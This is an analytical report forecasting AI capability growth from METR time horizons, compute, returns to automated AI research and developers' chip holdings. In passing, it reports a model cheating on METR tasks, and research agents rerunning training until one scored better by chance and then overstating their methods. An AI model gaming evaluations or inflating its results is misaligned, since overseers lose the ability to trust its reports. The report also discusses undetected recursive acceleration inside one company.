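### The forecast against the horizons of 2026

Growth in compute was not supposed to slow until 2028, so the forecast for 2026 is close to the old trend of doubling every seven months. The horizon grew much faster than that:

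| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon | Old trend, starting from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 5.6 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | November 2026 | about a working week | 11 hours |

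The figures for the two Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, she decided that this was much too low.

The last row comes from a new set of tests that METR published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

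METR replaced its tests because the old ones had become too easy. In January 2026, it had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only five took people 16 hours or more. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a correction to the analysis in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these three estimates reliable.

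The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At the current pace, that would shift the date of a milestone by about four months. If each doubling took 22 months, the shift would be more than two years.

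Under the rule, compute growth cannot explain the speedup. For the horizon to grow tenfold a year, R&D compute would have to grow about 13-fold, since 10^(1 ÷ 0.89) ≈ 13, but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about three- to fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The horizon has not kept the fixed relationship to compute that the forecast depends on.

One possible reason is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it began as a tiny share of their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending. METR's November results do not yet show this slowdown. Another possible reason is that AI has begun to speed up research on algorithms, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption.

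The main result also leaves out human researchers. An appendix includes them, assuming that they contribute two-thirds of the effort behind new algorithms and that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still affects the horizon directly through larger training runs. But the calculation doesn't account for AI systems doing much of the research, which might make research labor grow much faster than OpenAI's staff.

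The 2033 date for a one-month horizon now looks far too late. A working month is a little over four weeks, so a one-week horizon must double 2.1 times to reach one month. From November 2026, that would take until mid-2027 at the current pace or early 2028 at the old one. In both cases, AI would reach a one-month horizon before the slowdown had much effect.

OpenAI has also raised its spending forecast since 2025. If this postponed the slowdown by one year, the horizon would double another 1.7 times at the old seven-month pace before growth slowed. Those doublings would take about 26 months at the slower pace of 15 months each, so every later milestone would arrive about 14 months sooner than in the original forecast. The long delays would apply to harder milestones, such as tasks that take people years.

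### How long the effect takes to appear

Whitfill and colleagues assume that slower compute growth would affect progress immediately, which they acknowledge is a simplification. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expected progress to trail compute by two or three years, because developers need time to build the software for much larger training runs, find data for them and fix problems. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms for a while with existing chips, and companies expanding more slowly could learn to use their chips and staff better. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the reader expected progress to be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

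The reader also guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff today, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years. The second equation of Whitfill and colleagues allows a similar calculation. If a developer stops adding experimental compute, the growth rate of its algorithms halves after:

1 ÷ (λ × previous growth rate of *E*)

If experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year, its continuous growth rate was ln(4) ≈ 1.39:

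| λ | Time until algorithmic progress halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months |
| 0.3 | 29 months |

The reader's guess implies a λ of about 0.24 to 0.36. At those values, doubling the number of experiments speeds up discovery by only about a fifth, so a developer loses little at first when the number of experiments stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues use only the ratio of λ to β, so their estimates do not show whether λ is that low.

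A lag would shorten the delays in the forecast but not remove them. In the forecast, just over half of the growth in the horizon comes directly from larger training runs, and that part slows as soon as the runs grow more slowly. A lag would also make the effect of compute harder to see. If progress held up for two years after compute growth slowed, people could easily conclude that compute had never mattered much.

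### Text data and reinforcement learning

More compute helps pre-training only if there is enough text to train on. In 2025, Nesov expected natural text to run out around 2029. *Sparse* models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, get more from a given amount of compute but need more text. A 2022 study found that the ideal was about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta later found about 40 for its largest Llama 3 model. A model that activates one parameter in 32 needs about six times the Llama 3 ratio, or about 240 tokens per active parameter.

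Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, so the amount of text needed rises with the square root of compute. Two recent models had used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, and a developer can repeat the same text about five times with little loss:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 240 per active parameter | Repetitions of 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4e26 (estimate for GPT-6 Astra) | about 190 trillion | 5 |
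| 4e27 | 400 trillion | 10 |
| 5e28 (Nesov's projection for 2028–2029) | 1,400 trillion | 35 |

If Astra is this sparse, and pre-training used all of its compute, it would have needed about as much text as developers could supply without much loss. Post-training used some of that compute, so Astra probably needed less text. The shortage Nesov predicted should therefore have had little effect on Astra, but it could affect the next few generations. Nesov thought that repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times might work to some extent for the largest of these models, and that developers would probably also train on video.

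One reader doubted that repetition would work even that well, because the experiments behind the estimate used less than a trillion tokens. A much larger dataset may already contain many explanations of the same facts, so a model might learn less from repeating it. Nesov replied that good text is often worth repeating. In one of those experiments, a model trained twice on the best half of a dataset did better than one trained once on the whole dataset.

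Slower compute growth would give developers more time to solve the shortage of training text. If training compute grew 1.4-fold a year, the amount of text needed would grow only 1.18-fold a year. The shortage would still reduce the gain from each increase in compute, and Whitfill and colleagues' constant *s* does not account for this.

Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning could make up for a shortage of text. In one study, models got many attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when they had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. The training seemed to make models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, without enabling them to solve new ones. If that were always true, pre-training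 would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve.

Progress since then suggests that any such ceiling was higher than Nesov feared. The horizon grew from 2.3 hours for GPT-5 to about a working week for Astra, roughly 17 times as long, although METR changed its tests in between. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5's roughly 2e26 FLOP, so Astra used at least 4.7 times as much as GPT-5. At Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of *s*, a 4.7-fold increase in compute would about double the horizon. Even if GPT-5 had used only 5e25 FLOP, the extra compute would explain less than a fourfold increase in the horizon.

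Better methods must therefore account for much of the gain, but this does not show how much came from reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that gains increasingly came from post-training, and that more compute for initial training still helped.

The gains have also come gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the horizon was only a little over two hours by then. It had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

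Nesov's other doubt, that this training might not generalize far beyond mathematics and coding, has held up better. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November tests also included research tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

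### How the measure changes the size of the gap

A slowdown can look large on one measure of capability and negligible on another. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose training budget triples every year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.36-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows 11.4-fold a year for the first developer and 3.8-fold for the second:

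ln(3.8) ÷ ln(11.4) ≈ 0.55

The developer with the fixed budget makes the same progress at 55% of the speed. Starting both at GPT-4 in March 2023 and using METR's original seven-month trend, their formulas give:

| Year | 50% horizon, rising budget | 50% horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, rising budget | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
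| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 2035 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | almost 100% | 99% |

The success rates come within a percentage point of each other by 2035, but the horizons move further apart every year. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate. It usually lasts on a measure without one. Someone who needs AI for one-hour tasks would eventually notice little difference between the two developers, while someone who wants to hand over a year-long project would notice a growing one. The figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

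The two measures differ because long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose that a task consists of independent steps and that an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε. The longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases that length from about 69 steps to about 690.

This explains why the horizon can grow without limit, but real tasks are less simple. If each step succeeded or failed independently, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR found that it was about five times as long.

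The fixed budget also resembles what would happen if all developers stopped raising their budgets. At 55% of the old speed, the horizon would double about every 13 months, compared with the 22 months that fit Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. The estimates differ mainly because Fogelson and colleagues assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. This makes sense for one small developer that can learn from larger ones. In an industry-wide slowdown, the larger developers would also add experiments more slowly, so Whitfill and colleagues' assumption is more realistic.

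Equal increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Whitfill and colleagues used data from those years, so they may have overestimated the effect of compute. The fast growth since then is more impressive because each tenfold increase is harder at longer horizons.

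*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, like the degrees on a thermometer. Anyone who claims that progress has halved therefore needs to specify the measure. For planning, the most useful measure may be the length of real jobs that AI completes reliably, and on that measure AI is much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

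A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap persisted until compute growth slowed, and each doubling then took 15 months longer, the slowdown would delay a given horizon on real work by about six years more than the same horizon on METR's tests.

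## Whether automated AI research could get around a hardware limit

The delays in the previous section are based on the assumption that better algorithms require more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their time-horizon model therefore rules out a *software-only feedback loop*, in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If such a loop started, a chip shortage would matter much less, because a developer could keep advancing quickly on the chips it already had. Whether the loop can start depends largely on how far extra research labor can make up for a lack of experiments.

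### How the loop would work

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism in which AI systems take over research tasks and give a developer far more research labor than its staff can supply. That labor finds better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. A chip factory takes years to build, but a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately.

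Automation could greatly increase the amount of research labor. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at about today's running costs, one developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least several million researchers.

New ideas also become harder to find, so more labor does not guarantee faster progress. Suppose AI does all the research and experiments are never a limit. Labor then grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and the previous section's equation for algorithmic progress becomes:

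d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *A*^λ

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ ÷ β is called the returns to research effort, *r*. When *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, so the loop accelerates.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they call the uncertainty substantial, and at 0.95, the value in the time-horizon model, progress would slow down instead.

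### The ceiling set by experiments

Researchers usually cannot tell from theory whether a new method will work, so they have to train models with it, which takes compute. Careful planning saves some of that compute, but a developer that already plans its experiments as well as possible can go faster only with more chips.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function:

*Y* = [*aK*^ρ + (1−*a*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

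- *Y* is the pace of algorithmic progress, with today's pace as 1.
- *K* is the compute for experiments, with today's amount as 1.
- *L* is research labor, human and AI together, with today's amount as 1.
- *a* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and 1−*a* is the weight of labor.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. Below zero, research needs both, and a fixed amount of either one limits the pace.

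To find the limit, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without end. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks toward zero and only the compute term remains:

maximum *Y* = *a*^(1/ρ)

With *a* = 0.5, this gives:

ρ = −0.4: 0.5^(−2.5) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

ρ = −0.2: 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

Unlimited labor would therefore speed up research at most 5.7-fold in one case and 32-fold in the other. Smaller increases in labor have these effects:

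| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | no limit |

The value of ρ makes little difference for the first tenfold increase in labor, but it makes a sixfold difference once labor has grown a thousandfold, roughly from thousands of researchers to millions.

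The ceiling also depends on *a*, the weight for compute, and 0.5 is only a convenient assumption. At ρ = −0.4, a weight of 0.3 would raise the ceiling to about 20-fold, and a weight of 0.7 would lower it to 2.4-fold.

Research would slow after reaching its ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while extra labor no longer helped. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that with a negative ρ and fixed chips, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible. But even a temporary 32-fold speedup would produce more than two years of progress in a month.

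### Why the limit might be loose

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought answered the objection in detail in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labor and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2-fold and 100-fold. Epoch AI had used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that the loop would fizzle out before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

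Davidson thinks such figures are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas the loop would multiply it by thousands. The figures also measure the effect of hiring more workers and leave out the effect of workers thinking faster or having better ideas. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. That is a guess by only eight people, though, and excellent researchers still have to run the experiments they choose.

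Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero. One explanation is that companies eventually reorganize production around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks instead of years.

A more specific disagreement is about which experiments research needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Davidson argues that the number of experiments would grow during the loop even if the number of chips did not. Critics reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not increase the number of these near-frontier experiments, because an experiment and the largest run become more capable by the same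 factor and the ratio between them stays the same.

Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that for a decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. That is good evidence against a very strict limit but weaker evidence against a loose one, because developers were also hiring many more researchers.

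The trend has reversed at OpenAI, where total computing power has recently grown faster than training compute. The fast progress of 2026 therefore does not show that researchers can do without large experiments.

Davidson also finds a low ceiling implausible. With unlimited labor, a developer could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every piece of software it uses. He doubts that the ceiling on the resulting speedup is below tenfold, and somewhat doubts that it is below thirtyfold. He concedes that a critic could still accept a low ceiling. No one has ever had unlimited research labor, so neither side can cite an example.

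His own best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. A developer whose algorithms improved a thousandfold in a year would fall far short of that threshold but would still leave its rivals well behind.

### Two opposite estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate substitution from the behavior of AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. The idea is to see how far a company shifts toward compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff:

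ln(*K* ÷ *H*) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

*H* is the number of human staff, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute well enough that there is no ceiling.

Their first model gave a σ of 2.58. Their second, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

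| Basis of the estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling when *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, raw compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | none |
| Davidson's best guess | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 | 32× or more |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | about −0.4 | about 6× |
| Range of economic estimates | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.2 to −0.15 | 2× to 100× |
| AI companies, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | far below zero | 1× |

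The two results for AI companies conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As each operation became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they were substituting it for labor. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that labor could not replace the experiments.

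The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of their second equation, leaving only headcount for the equation to explain, so the second estimate is especially weak. The first estimate uses better data but doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

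Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also call the evidence on compute mixed. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The loop also needs AI that can do the research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

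Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may speed up only modestly. If the 26% were a share of working time, and people did the rest no faster than before, research would speed up by at most 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the tasks left to people. In its model, more efficient AI supplies more labor for the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. The model leaves out experimental compute, so the obstacle it describes is separate from a hardware limit.

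*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether agents could carry out a whole research project. The agents had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

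OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the existing method. More generous scoring gave Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated how original and useful their methods were. People would have to check all such work, so it would save less labor.

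Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them. They also used compute on pointless reruns, so more chips would probably not have helped much. The test covers only one discovery and measures the quality of AI labor, so it provides little evidence about ρ.

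AI agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved a chip-level program used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, by more than 15% over the best human versions. Expert engineers found that the system used a similar strategy to the best humans but executed it better. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI systems helped with four recent improvements. People made the deeper improvements, such as the Muon training method, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

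The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI has also used AI for larger pieces of development, with Sol working from a fairly loose prompt. Research without a clear score remains harder for AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies as early evidence, and notes that many earlier tests covered only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

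In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated how far AI was from an acceleration that could sustain itself without more people or chips. They calculated that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

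This rough calculation is based on engineers' beliefs about their own productivity, but it agrees with Epoch AI's test that the loop had not become self-sustaining by autumn 2026. Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold soon.

### How much of the fall in prices comes from software

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

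Better hardware explains little of this. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 8.7 (13 ÷ 1.5) for everything else. Better software accounts for only part of that, because prices also fall when companies accept lower profits.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, separated the two by looking at open-weight models. Any company can serve these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed a threefold fall each year to algorithms. Combining their estimate with the 13-fold figure gives a rough breakdown:

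| Part of the fall | Factor a year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.5× | 16% |
| Algorithms | 3× | 43% |
| Everything else | 2.9× | 41% |
| Total | 13× | 100% |

The third row includes the effects of price competition and, as Genewein and colleagues point out, more efficient ways of serving models. It also reflects differences between the studies, because Gundlach and colleagues used different tests and found that prices fell only 5- to 10-fold a year overall.

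The timing of the price declines suggests that shrinking profit margins play a large role. Prices fall at a rate of about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers briefly charge a premium for new abilities. The later rate is close to what improvements in hardware and algorithms would produce by themselves (1.5 × 3 = 4.5).

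The threefold figure matters most for the feedback loop because it means that each year a fixed set of chips could run about three times as many AI workers of a given ability as the year before. That raises *L* in the production function but doesn't provide more compute for large experiments. Developers found these improvements while their experimental compute was growing quickly, and they might find fewer if it stopped growing.

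Making existing abilities cheaper is also different from reaching new ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models became larger and reasoned at greater length. When they held the cost constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. Developers have typically used more compute to reach a new level of ability, then reduced the cost of running models at that level.

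### If the loop starts while one developer is ahead

Suppose two developers follow the same path and one automates its research three months before the other. Both had been improving their algorithms threefold a year. If automation makes progress *s* times as fast, then by the time the second developer automates its own research, the first is ahead by:

advantage in algorithms = 3^(0.25 × *s*)

| Pace after automation | Advantage after three months |
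|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.3× |
| 5.7 times as fast (the ceiling at ρ = −0.4) | 4.7× |
| 10 times as fast | 16× |
| 32 times as fast (the ceiling at ρ = −0.2) | about 6,600× |

The second developer is still only three months behind, but those months matter much more. The last row is an extreme case because it requires almost unlimited labor from the first day and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

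Several things would reduce the leader's advantage. A frontier training run can take three months or more, so the leader might finish only one before its rival reached the point where the leader had started. During that run, the leader would depend on post-training to improve its existing models. Its automated researchers would also need the same chips as its experiments and customers. Ideas also spread between companies, though perhaps too slowly to matter if progress became ten times as fast.

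The value of ρ also affects whether a head start or a larger stock of chips matters more. If ρ is negative and both developers have abundant AI labor, the pace of research is close to *a*^(1/ρ) × *K*, which is proportional to compute. A rival that automated later but had more chips could then overtake the leader. Automating research would then make hardware more important to the race, because labor would no longer limit the pace of research. If ρ is close to zero or positive, the leader could extend its lead even with fewer chips.

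Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use such an acceleration to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might act first to prevent it. Much of the acceleration could happen inside one company before competitors or governments knew it had begun.

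## How much computing power each leading developer has

OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably used more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million and 1.6 million H100s, respectively. Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million, but its spending has since grown faster than OpenAI's. It has also signed contracts worth about $900 billion, mostly for computing power it does not have yet.

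### How outsiders estimate it

Most developers do not publish how many chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the institute works it out from electrical power, cloud bills, chip sales and satellite images of data centers.

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Converting power to chips requires knowing how much each chip draws. With its share of the server and other IT equipment, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) draws about 1,453 watts. A Blackwell GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s. OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that its new chips each year matched what Nvidia was selling. By the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip:

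computing power: 1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents

power: 1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W ≈ 4,240 W

4.01 ÷ 0.00424 MW ≈ 945 H100-equivalents per MW

1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents

The full model, which also includes OpenAI's older, less efficient A100s, has a median estimate of 1.74 million. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 GW is IT power. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it is total facility power, in which case OpenAI had only a little over 1 million.

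OpenAI's cloud bills provide a check on the estimate based on power. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the bills imply 506,000 and the power figure implies 384,000.

For Anthropic in 2024, the cloud bill is the main evidence. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of that year the company was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100-equivalent for each hour:

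$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

The 2025 estimate comes from a less reliable source, a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but the memo's figure is about 74% of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it also uses cheaper chips, which could explain the gap. About half of its power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Blackwell, so the estimate uses 865 H100-equivalents per MW instead of 945.

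SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because its owner, SpaceX, has published chip counts for its two data centers in Memphis. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 278,000. A model based on satellite images suggests that the second phase of Colossus 2 was not yet running in January 2026.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
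|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1× |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Epoch AI is more confident that Anthropic was behind OpenAI and that SpaceXAI was fifth.

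The totals also depend on what counts as a developer's own computing power. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and including the chips it uses for this could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips when cloud companies sell access to its models, so its total already includes them.

### Owning chips and using them

Google probably owns more AI computing power than any other company, but its AI lab may not have the most. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of it in its own TPU chips. About 69% of that total, or the equivalent of 3.42 million H100s, was installed and running.

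Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half still served DeepMind's models, because business customers use Gemini through Google Cloud. The other half also runs advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.57 million H100-equivalents

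DeepMind's share of the total is plausibly between a third and two-thirds. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. TPUs cost Google much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia chips, so DeepMind may well have had more computing power for research than OpenAI.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents of computing power, of which about 1.7 million were running. It used roughly half of the running capacity to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its social networks. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

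### Spending in 2026

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 comes to an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If Anthropic started from $9.9 billion a quarter and both growth rates continued, it would catch up after:

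ln(12.5 ÷ 9.9) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.8 years

It would probably take somewhat longer, because OpenAI's spending was rising through the year and its third quarter was likely above the average.

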